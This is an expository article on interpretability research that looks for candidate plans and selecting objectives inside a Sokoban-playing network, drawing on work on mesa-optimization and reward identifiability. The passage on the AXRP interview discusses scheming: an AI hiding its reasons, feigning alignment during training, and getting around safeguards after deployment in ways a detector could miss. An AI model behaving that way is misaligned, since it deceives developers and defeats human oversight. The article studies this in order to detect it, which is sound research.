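# Finding the plans a neural network considers and the objective that chooses between them

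## What it means for a network to hold several plans and pick one

A neural network that plays a game outputs one action at a time, and watching those actions does not reveal whether it has already computed later ones. Some networks do compute later moves in advance, and researchers can read these moves from the network's internal numbers well before it makes them. When a network works out more than one course of action for the same situation, something has to select one. This could be an objective, which researchers might read off and compare with what the designers intended, or a mechanism with no objective in it. Research on these questions is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

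In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Suppose a level has a single box, and its target is below it and to the right. The player can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally good. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built such a level for a network that had learned the game, and found that the network represented both routes before one suppressed the other.

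The first push cannot answer that. A network might hold nothing beyond the next push, having learned that boxes in such positions go down. It might hold one whole route and never represent the other. Or it might hold both for a while, at least in part, along with some mechanism that settles the matter. All of these can produce the same push. ("Consider" means only that the network represents a route internally. It implies no deliberation in the human sense.)

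### Plans and search

Guez and colleagues introduced the design of the Sokoban network in 2019 and claimed that it plans internally, but they did not define this precisely. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) therefore set out definitions in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, a_t for every time t after the present moment t₀. This definition alone is easy to satisfy, since anything that acts performs some sequence of actions.

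Their next definition brings in the network. Let z_t be the network's internal state at time t, s_k a hypothetical state of the game at a later time k, and m a simple model such as logistic regression, which sorts cases into classes by a weighted sum. The network causally represents a plan if two conditions hold:

- Prediction: m can extract the plan accurately enough, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average for later times k.
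- Causality: when a researcher modifies z_t, the plan changes in the way that m indicates, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) still holds.

In the two-route level, m would take the network's state before the first push and predict, for each square, which way the box will go next if it reaches that square. If the predictions match what later happens, the prediction condition holds. A researcher then changes the internal state until m outputs "right" where it had output "down". If the box now goes right, the causality condition holds too.

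This definition can confirm only the plan that the network follows. The prediction condition compares m's output with the actions the network goes on to take, and the network never takes the actions of the route it rejects. A candidate plan is one of two or more plans, complete or partial, that a network represents for the same situation. Confirming a candidate that the network doesn't pick requires another kind of evidence.

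Search is the more demanding notion. Taufeeque and colleagues define a search algorithm as one that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The evaluation can rely on heuristics and partial models, and the plans need not reach a solution. They do require the network to represent the competing plans explicitly and select among them.

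*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning differently. Earlier definitions assumed an explicit world model, a component built to predict what each action will lead to, which the Sokoban network lacks. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It accepts signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. A network that builds one route, runs into a wall and repairs the route could pass this test without ever holding two routes at once. This matters when looking for an objective, because repair can rely on a check for whether a route is blocked, while choosing between two open routes requires a way to rank them.

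Both accounts base their idea of search on programs that people have written, and learned search may look different. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a search can run over constraints instead of solutions. For example, a chess player may look for threats, because every successful line must deal with them, but a threat is not a sequence of moves. A network that worked this way could search without containing anything a researcher would recognise as two plans. Failure to find candidate plans is therefore weak evidence that a network does not search.

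### What does the choosing

A selection rule is the mechanism that chooses one plan from the candidates. It is easy to identify in hand-written programs. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) list the parts that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model of which state follows from which action, a heuristic for deciding which states to explore, and a value function that picks the final plan. The route-finding program A* uses path length as its value function, while the chess engine Stockfish applies a learned evaluation to the positions at the end of the move sequences it considers. Both programs have a selecting objective, also called an inner reward or mesa-objective, which is the score that the selection rule uses to compare the outcomes of plans.

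A trained network can select a plan without scoring the outcomes of its candidates. If its internal signal for "down" is slightly stronger than its signal for "right", it will go down whenever the two are otherwise tied, wherever that leads. Or the network might build its routes step by step, with the first route to connect box and target suppressing the rest. It would then usually pick a short route, even though nothing in the network had measured length, and from outside this would look much like a preference for short routes. It is only a hypothesis that candidate plans in trained networks have scores at all.

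The selecting objective also differs from the training reward, the signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. In Sokoban, the reward is −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and +10 for finishing the level. The two-route level is useful because routes of the same length earn the same total reward, so any preference between them comes from the network.

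Value functions are easy to confuse with a selecting objective because they are inside the network. A value function estimates the future reward to expect from a state or, in the case of a Q function, from an action in a state. The Sokoban network has an output, the critic, that estimates this for the current position and is used in training. But the critic and the output that chooses actions are separate layers that read the same internal state, and neither feeds into the other. The critic also gives only one number for the whole position, whereas choosing between routes would require one for each route. Finding an accurate value estimate in a network is therefore not enough to identify the selecting objective without evidence that the selection rule uses that estimate.

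Interest in objectives that select between plans comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that do well on the training objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The definition depends only on a system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a way to do this was run by the cap's designer and not by the cap.

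"Risks from Learned Optimization" shows why a mesa-optimizer's objective matters with the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. Every door in training happens to be red, so the agent could do equally well by scoring plans on whether they reach a door or on whether they reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives send it to different places. Once training has ended, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training reward. If it selects plans by an internal score, that score determines what it does in mazes that training never covered, and it may competently pursue the wrong thing. Good behaviour during training cannot rule this out, but examining the score itself might.

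Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The word "explicitly" is also open to dispute. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk on the Sokoban work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They present their network as a concrete mesa-optimizer and describe what they found in it as "sort of a value function". How closely it resembles a value function depends on exactly what the selection rule takes as input.

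### The tools

A network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The Sokoban network has about 1.29 million of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. A plan for one level would be in the activations, while a tendency to prefer down over right across levels would be in the weights.

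A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each possible answer, it multiplies the activations by a learned list of numbers and adds up the results, then returns the answer with the highest total. The smallest probes Bush and colleagues trained take 32 activations from one square of the grid and choose among five answers (up, down, left, right, never). These probes have only 160 parameters, so they can do little computation of their own. To measure how much a probe could predict without the network's activations, they also trained probes on the raw picture of the board.

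Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a probe may extract information in a way unrelated to the network's own computation. In an example from NicholasKees and janus, a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Researchers therefore need causal interventions, in which they change activations or weights and see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts.

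The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component by setting it to zero or to its average value. In the 2025 work on Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one of the network's internal gates with its average, and performance fell by less than 3%. When they did the same to the network's main internal state, the network solved no levels. Ablation shows whether the network needs a component, but not what that component contains.

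Activation patching is more specific. *MURANO* (2026) defines it as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another input, and measuring how the output changes. For example, two copies of the two-route level might differ only in that one has a wall across the right-hand route. If inserting activations from the walled copy into a run on the open copy makes the network act as though the wall were there, those activations carry the information about the wall.

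Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations in order to push behaviour one way. The direction can come from a probe. In their 2024 paper Taufeeque and colleagues look for the smallest edit that raises a probe's output for a given answer to a level α. With h for the activations and p for the probe's list of numbers, the edited activations are

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h).

The edit moves the activations along p just far enough for the probe's output p·h to reach α, and changes nothing if the output already exceeds α. Choosing α takes some trial and error, because the behaviour stays the same if α is too low and the agent starts to act at random if it is too high. An edit may therefore fail because it was the wrong size, or succeed by forcing the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

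The logit lens is a tool from work on language models. A language model's output head turns the last layer's activations into a probability for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that head to a middle layer to show which words the model would favour if its computation stopped there. Several words can score well at once, which suggests that the model may be considering several plans, but a list of likely next words isn't enough to establish that.

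Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or learned units in activation space that each represent one interpretable property. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels by learning to reconstruct the activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains that transcoders extend this idea from representations to computation by learning a sparse dictionary that maps a component's input to its output. Researchers can then trace which features give rise to which others. But in the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that every interpretable feature from their autoencoders already existed in a single channel, usually in an equally clean or cleaner form.

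### Five questions to ask of each network

Comparing the definitions above suggests five questions, though none of these papers proposes the list as a test.

1. Are two plans decodable at once? A probe that gives one route now and another route later fits repair as well as it fits comparison. Nor is it enough for a probe to give 50% to each route. It may simply be unable to tell which single route the network holds.

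2. Is the unchosen plan causally live? The losing route might be a leftover that affects nothing. One test is to ablate the winner and see whether the network carries out the loser. Strengthening the loser is weaker evidence, because the edit may write in a plan that was not there before. Timing matters in both cases, since a network that gets a few more steps of computation can produce a new plan from scratch.

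3. Is there a quantity per plan that predicts the choice? It has to exist separately for each candidate, and before the choice is settled. A number that climbs as one route wins may only be recording the result.

4. Does editing that quantity flip the choice? Ideally the edit leaves both plans as they were and changes only their standing. This is hard to arrange where the strength of a plan's representation is itself the quantity, because raising the score then also means writing the plan in more firmly.

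5. What does the quantity track in new situations? In training, the reward a route earns, its length and the speed with which the network completes it will mostly go together. Researchers have to build cases that pull them apart, as blue doors do in the maze example. If the quantity keeps following some property of where the plans lead, the network has a selecting objective, and that property is what it selects for. If it follows the order in which plans were completed, or a fixed leaning toward one direction, the network has a selection rule and no objective that anyone could read off.

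## Why a selecting objective might exist, and how much of it could be identified

Three of the five questions above are about a quantity attached to each candidate plan. A trained network may not contain such a quantity, and the arguments for expecting one are mostly theoretical. In a January 2025 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the 2024 Sokoban paper, gave a testable version of the case for expecting one.

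### The scored-plans hypothesis

Garriga-Alonso wants to detect scheming, by which he means an AI with its own goals taking actions its developers would reject if they knew the reasons, and hiding those reasons. He supposed that such an AI would have to plan, and pictured this planning as search in the sense defined earlier, with some internal criterion for comparing possible futures.

Much of this would be hard to interpret, because researchers may not understand how a very capable network represents a future or turns that representation into an evaluation. But the process has to end in a set of numbers somewhere in the activations, and the best of them has to determine what the network does. Garriga-Alonso hoped to look for a mechanism that "picks the best number out of many" without first interpreting the plans. He expected to find it in other circumstances too, perhaps thousands of times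 in one network, and proposed to catalogue the instances. If they behaved coherently, researchers might be able to tell when the network predicts a large reward, or set the numbers to zero to prevent it from pursuing long-term goals. They could also work backwards from the numbers to whatever produces them.

Picking the best number out of many is a very broad signature. Any network that scores each possible action and takes the highest-scoring one does this, even if it represents nothing beyond the next action. To support the hypothesis, the numbers would have to be scores for plans and depend on where those plans lead.

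Filan also objected that choosing the best of many actions need not serve a long-term goal. For example, if he liked waving his left arm, he could score the actions open to him, add 1,000 points to any that involved waving it, and choose the highest-scoring one. Garriga-Alonso replied that a network would express short-term goals more efficiently as cached skills, much as people raise an arm without thinking about which muscles to move. He accepted that some short-term goals would turn up anyway, and hoped that researchers could distinguish them from long-term ones.

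His reply is based on efficiency, which is also a main argument against expecting search at all. If caching a response takes less computation than comparing outcomes, a network may also cache the opening moves of a long plan, provided that similar situations came up often enough in training. Whether a network searches may therefore depend more on whether the situation is new than on how distant the goal is. This fits Garriga-Alonso's own example of a dancer who may have to think explicitly about how to move an arm while learning an unfamiliar technique.

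By the time Filan interviewed him, Garriga-Alonso said he wasn't sure he entirely believed the hypothesis. Conversations at the workshop where the interview took place had led him to think that scheming might be "a lot more reactive". An AI might want to do something, notice that it won't get the chance unless it appears aligned, and do whatever seems aligned at that moment. This reasoning is short and doesn't involve comparing possible futures, so a detector built to find such comparisons could miss it. Filan answered that playing along during training may take little planning, but that getting around human safeguards after deployment may take a lot. Garriga-Alonso agreed, provided the safeguards are complicated enough. He concluded that his picture of planning may have been wrong, but that planning was still worth studying.

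### Replacing the score

If a network does score plans, researchers might be able to change what the score measures. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed this under the name "Retarget the Search". The proposal makes two assumptions:

- The network has an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as human values or the user's intention. This relies on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the claim that different learners arrive at similar concepts.
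- Training produces a general-purpose search process, meaning one that can pursue different goals depending on its input.

Researchers would then find the concept and the search process, and rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network's selecting objective differs from the objective its designers trained it on. It would leave the outer alignment problem, which is choosing the right target. He thinks researchers would probably have to write the target in the network's own concepts and repeat the rewiring during training, while the search is still forming. He does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the right concept may exist inside the network but be very fuzzy.

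The second assumption matters more here, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah disputed it in the comments on Wentworth's essay. He gave it a low prior probability because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He also argued that search is computationally inefficient. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the task is generating those candidates.

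Singling out one plan from 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 yes-or-no decisions. Picking the best of a million candidates accounts for about 20 of them, and picking the best of ten accounts for between three and four. Whatever proposes the candidates has to make the remaining decisions. A researcher could therefore identify the selecting objective correctly and still not know why the network behaves as it does. For example, if every candidate starts by pushing the box down, a score that favours going right has no effect.

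Wentworth answered that heuristics can be general. A* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to explore. Ignoring a maze's walls gives one such estimate, the straight-line distance, which works for any pair of points. Shah replied that a network that only ever pursues one goal would probably acquire heuristics specific to that goal. Another commenter made a similar point about the chess engine Stockfish. If someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, neither its heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win nor its table of solved endgames would help.

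The two moved closer to agreement. Wentworth had in mind a search routine that a network calls repeatedly on subproblems, with only the outermost call retargeted. Shah found that architecture plausible but still expected trained systems to be more closely tuned to their domains and to rely less on search. As evidence of retargetable search, Wentworth pointed to people, such as a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and setting moderation policies for a website. But he conceded that most people act mostly from cached habits.

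Identifying an objective requires less than replacing it. If a network compared ten plans using a score that training had tied inseparably to one goal, researchers could still learn what the score measures. One commenter suggested using that knowledge to restart training with changed settings until the network acquires a better target. The Stockfish objection therefore counts against retargeting, but much less against the scored-plans hypothesis.

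### Choosing without a score

Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, doubts that researchers could recognise a learned search even when looking at one. A search may run over actions, outcomes, or points in between, such as the chokepoints of a maze. It may start from one option and keep modifying it, or start from all of them and discard half at each step. A definition that covers all these cases would include roughly any process that generates options, repeatedly turns them into new ones, and finally chooses an action. Hudson calls this definition useless because it is too broad to guide anyone inspecting a network, but a narrower one may exclude the kind of search the network uses.

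A commenter argued that language models already search, since they evaluate every possible next word fragment and choose the one that seems most probable. Hudson replied that the relevant output is the whole distribution over next fragments, and that producing one distribution does not require search. On this view, the choice of the next fragment is not evidence of search, even though it is the most visible case of a language model choosing among many options.

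Hudson's list of the steps that can make up a search separates evaluating, which assigns scores to options, from comparing, which ranks options without scores and perhaps without global consistency. A network that only compares could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores fits those choices, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Such a network has candidate plans and a selection rule but no selecting objective. Hudson expects many forms of search to imply no overall goal, and suggests looking for individual steps such as evaluation, though only to make the problem easier.

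### What training might favour

The main argument for learned search is that it generalises. A network that must handle many situations cannot store a response to each one, but a search procedure can work out a response to a new one. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019, along with a related one about compactness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, likewise note that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation. If training favours compact solutions, it may favour a network that stores an objective and works out the actions from it.

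The same pressure can produce planning that doesn't score plans. Before turning to Sokoban, Garriga-Alonso's team studied a network that solved mazes by filling in dead ends. It treated any open square with walls on three sides as a wall, and repeated this until only the path from the agent to the goal remained. This method finds the route without needing to score any route, but it works only in mazes without loops.

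Garriga-Alonso attributes this to the environment. In the maze, only the agent's location changed, and the network had an activation for every location, so it could represent all the possible states at once. Sokoban has far too many arrangements of boxes for that, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. He therefore expects stronger pressure towards planning in Sokoban. If he is right, results from mazes are weak evidence about harder problems, and the Sokoban results may not extend to domains where mistakes are easy to correct.

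Another possibility is that training produces many drives instead of one objective. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent need not aim at reward itself. Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop, describes an agent as a collection of learned influences, or shards, each active in certain contexts. As Filan summarised the view on AXRP, a maze agent may have one shard for finding cheese and another against it, and the more strongly active one determines what the agent does. Turner's work on maze agents, covered in a later section, gives the idea some support. Garriga-Alonso considered the theory more right than wrong, and thought that even his Sokoban network might contain something like a simple preference for moving right.

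A network can have shards and still choose between plans by scoring them. Suppose that each drive i gives a plan P a value vᵢ(P), and that the situation x sets the drive's weight wᵢ(x). The plan's score is then Σᵢ wᵢ(x)·vᵢ(P), and the network could choose the plan with the highest score. Researchers would find a score for every plan, and editing it would change the choice. But because the weights would vary with the situation, a score measured in one set of levels might not predict choices in another.

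These arguments suggest that a network is more likely to score its plans where situations are varied, mistakes have serious consequences, and a few plausible candidates take little compute to generate. Scoring should be less likely where training repeats similar cases. None of the arguments shows that a given network scores its plans.

### What the choice shows and what the scores add

Suppose a network represents plans A, B and C, scores them 2, 5 and 3, and chooses B, which has the highest score.

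A researcher who sees only the choice learns that B scores at least as high as A and C, but not how A and C compare. If the researcher then blocks route B, the network takes C, which shows that C scores above A. After enough experiments like this, the researcher knows the order B, C, A but not the gaps between their scores. Any strictly increasing transformation, meaning one that keeps higher scores higher, gives new scores that select the same plan from every set of options. Gambles can distinguish some of these scorings, as the table shows. In the gamble, the network chooses between C for certain and an even chance of A or B, and it picks the option with the higher average score.

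| Scores | A | B | C | Plan chosen | C for certain, or an even chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, highest wins | 2 | 5 | 3 | B | The gamble (3.5 against 3) |
| Multiplied by 10, plus 7, highest wins | 27 | 57 | 37 | B | The gamble (42 against 37) |
| Same order, different gaps, highest wins | 0 | 5 | 3 | B | C (2.5 against 3) |
| Sign reversed, lowest wins | −2 | −5 | −3 | B | The gamble (−3.5 against −3) |

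Mistakes can also give information about the gaps between scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider a chooser who picks option 1 over option 2 with probability exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. G is an option's total reward, and β sets how reliably the better option wins. With β = 1 and the original scores, B beats C about 88% of the time and C beats A about 73% of the time. If A's score were 0, C would beat A about 95% of the time. Such choices therefore give more information than perfectly consistent ones, but, as Skalse and colleagues point out, only if the errors follow this formula exactly. If β is unknown, doubling it and halving every score gives the same probabilities.

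Reading the scores from the activations would show the gaps between them, so we could predict how large an edit would change the choice, which we could not do from observing choices alone. Adding slightly more than 2 to C's score should make the network choose C, while A would need slightly more than 3. If edits of those sizes change the choice and smaller ones do not, the network uses these scores to choose, and their scale is a property of the network.

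Different objectives can give the same scores to three plans, so you can't tell from the scores alone what is being measured. Suppose plans A, B and C score 2, 5 and 3, and take 8, 5 and 7 steps. The score could then be 10 minus the number of steps. If the plans also leave the box 2, 5 and 3 squares from the nearest wall, the score could equally be that distance. Only new plans on which the two measures differ can tell them apart, such as a long route that leaves the box far from any wall.

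### Different rewards, same choices

The examples so far give each plan a single score. If the score is instead a sum of rewards for individual steps, many different sets of rewards lead to the same choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this because designers often add extra rewards to speed up training and risk changing what the agent learns to do. They showed that one form of extra reward is safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each move from s to s′ add

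F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. An agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses when it moves back, so it cannot profit by going round in circles.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this does to the total for a plan that starts in state s₀ and ends after N steps in state s_N. Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. If U is the original total, the new one is

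U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

All plans for the same situation start in the same state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes their scores by the same amount. If s₀ has a potential of 4 and every end state has a potential of 0, the scores of 2, 5 and 3 become −2, 1 and −1, and B still has the highest score by the same margins.

The end states must have zero potential, which Ng and colleagues did not state explicitly. If A ends in a state with a potential of 6 and γ = 1, A's total becomes 2 + 6 − 4 = 4, so A beats B. Grześ gives an example in which one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the extra rewards make the worse ending score higher whenever γ is greater than 10/99.

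Part of the Sokoban reward has this form if future rewards are not discounted. The +1 for putting a box on a target and the −1 for taking one off are changes in a potential equal to the number of boxes on targets. Every plan that finishes the level ends with the same number, so this part of the reward adds the same total to each and cannot affect the choice between them. A researcher who found an internal bonus for placing boxes could easily take it for one of the network's goals, although removing it would not change which of these plans the network chooses.

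An apparent difference in reward can also be a difference in starting estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning and behave indistinguishably under a broad class of policies.

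Skalse and colleagues extend this analysis to other kinds of evidence. For each kind they ask which rewards would fit equally well even with unlimited data:

| Evidence | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every action that is optimal in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often an agent takes each action, if its errors follow a known formula | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is split among an action's possible results |
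| The Q function | How reward is split among an action's possible results |
| The total reward of every complete sequence of moves | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for moves that can never occur |

Researchers might hope to find evidence like the Q function inside a network. This function estimates the value of each action in each state. It rules out potential-based shaping, but it determines only the average reward over an action's possible results. If a push leads to either of two squares with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 fit the Q function as well as 2 and 2. Results that cannot occur in the training environment do not affect the average, so their rewards could be anything.

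Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit the Q function from the original environment perfectly and still take any average value for actions whose effects differ in a new environment. The proof requires a reward that may depend on the state an action leads to. In such cases, researchers could not use an accurate value function from training to identify the network's objective in a new environment.

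### What access to the network adds

So far we have assumed that the network takes the plan with the highest score. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p, the planner, turns a reward function into a policy. Observers see only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to that policy, since a planner can return π for every input.

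The choice of plan B therefore fits a network that maximises the original scores and one that minimises their negatives. It also fits a network with no reward that is simply built to choose B, and one that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. Under any reasonable measure of complexity, the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, and reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost no complexity. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. They conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

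Their argument concerns an observer who knows the policy perfectly but cannot look inside. Researchers with access to a network can look for the planner. They can check whether the mechanism that selects a plan takes a separate number for each candidate as input. If it does, that would rule out a network built to choose B regardless. They can raise one number at a time to see whether the mechanism selects the highest or the lowest. They can also read the scores of rejected plans and measure the gaps between them. Access could therefore remove much of the ambiguity about the planner if the network has parts that correspond to plans and scores.

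The sign of the selecting objective is ambiguous. If a network takes the plan with the lowest number, researchers could describe that number as a penalty the network minimises or as a reward it works against, and no further measurement would distinguish the two descriptions. Defining the selecting objective as whatever the selection rule favours fixes the sign by convention. This convention is a small normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary.

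Access to a network's internals does not show what the score measures beyond the cases researchers have examined, and it does not always separate an objective from a prediction. A network might give the right-hand route a low score because it predicts that the box will get stuck there, or because it disfavours going right. Researchers can change the prediction or the evaluation and observe the effect on the other if the network computes them in separate places. But if training has merged them, the split between them may be as arbitrary as the one between planner and reward. The choice between differently shaped rewards can be arbitrary too. A network that computes only a total for each plan contains no rewards for individual steps, so nothing in it favours one set of step rewards over another.

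### What it would take to find none

The hypothesis could also be false of a particular network, and Hudson thinks showing this would be useful. Conclusive evidence that a model does not search would suggest that it generalises less well, which could make deception less likely. But failing to find scores is not conclusive evidence, because the tool may be too weak to detect them.

An empty result is stronger evidence that a network has no scores when the tool is more likely to detect scores that exist. If researchers start at 50% and their tool raises a false alarm in 5% of networks without scores, an empty result lowers the probability that the network has them to 5% when the tool detects 95% of real scores, but only to about 30% when it detects 60%. For most interpretability tools, nobody knows this detection rate. A linear probe for value estimates failed on the Sokoban network, for example,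 but the estimates may be either absent or present in a form that such a probe cannot read.

Researchers can measure the tool's detection rate directly by running it on networks of similar size and design that are known to score their plans, for instance because they built the scoring in. Even with a good rate on those networks, the tool could miss scoring that arises in ordinary training, which may take a different form. If the tool finds no scoring, that result applies only to situations like those tested, because a network that chooses by habit in familiar levels might compare outcomes in unfamiliar ones.

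A better way to reach a negative result is to find out how the network does choose. For example, once researchers know that the maze network fills in dead ends, they can explain its path without any scores. For a network with several candidate plans, the explanation would have to predict which one the network chooses, including in new levels and after edits to the activations. It would also have to rule out any other way for the rejected plans to influence the action. One test is to ablate everything outside the proposed mechanism and check that the network still makes the same choices.

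## What probes show about the plans of a network that plays Sokoban

Many game-playing programs plan because their designers gave them a model of the game and a procedure for searching through it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that had neither and learned only from the rewards it earned in play. They argued that it had learned to plan anyway. They tested it mainly on Sokoban, because a wrong push can't be undone and there are too many levels to memorise.

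Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The levels come in three grades of difficulty. Guez and colleagues made the medium set from levels that a smaller trained network failed ten times in a row, and the hard set from levels that a stronger network failed ten times.

Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network in 2024 with the reward described earlier, which subtracts 0.1 per step. (Guez and colleagues list a penalty of only 0.01.) Training also penalized delay by discounting future rewards by 3% per step, so the 10 points for finishing a level in 30 steps count for only about 4 at the start.

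The design is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores two sets of 32 numbers for every square and carries them forward in time. A layer updates each square using the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through them three times, in passes called ticks, before each move. After the third tick, an output stage uses the whole grid to compute a probability for each of the four moves and the critic's estimate of future reward.

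### A network that benefits from waiting

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A network that plans should handle new situations, learn from little data, and perform better when given more time to compute. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven.

To test the effect of extra computing time, researchers held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network went on computing. The success rate on medium levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

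Extra time could help without any planning, because information spreads from square to square and a few more ticks might give the network a fuller picture of the current position. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved only after six extra "thinking steps". Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, it pushed a box straight towards a target and blocked another box's way. With time to think, it moved the boxes in an order that kept the way open. However, the overall success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

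They also found that the network delays without being made to. The player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it was without touching a box, even though every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Three experiments suggest that this pacing gives the network time to compute:

- When they forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
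- When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network made the same next 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with a "wait" action that cost less than moving, waiting replaced much of the pacing, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

Training therefore seems to have favoured the delay. But a probe for whether the network was currently in a cycle did poorly, so we have little sign that the network represents its own pacing. The experiments also don't show what the network uses the extra time for. It could be comparing several plans or extending a single one.

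### Reading a plan square by square

To find out what the network computes in that time, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict what will happen next on each square. After the network played a level, they gave every square two labels for each step. One is the direction in which a box next leaves the square, and the other is the direction from which the player next enters it. A label is "never" if its event doesn't happen after that step.

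The researchers trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100%. "Never" is the correct answer for most squares, so they averaged the F1 scores of the five possible answers to prevent a probe from scoring well by always answering "never".

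The probes on the network's activations did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly improved predictions from the activations, but it greatly improved predictions from the picture. So the network stores what will happen on a square mostly in its activations at that square.

Applying a probe to every square of the board gives a map of arrows. These usually join up into routes from boxes to targets, even though the probe makes each prediction from the activations of one square and nothing in its training favours connected routes. The routes often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but most of the mistakes disappear as the level goes on.

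### How the plans form

Bush and colleagues then held the player still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The arrows became better predictions of what the network would later do. In levels built to make this easy to see, some routes grew forwards from a box and others grew backwards from a target until they met. Several routes could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once.

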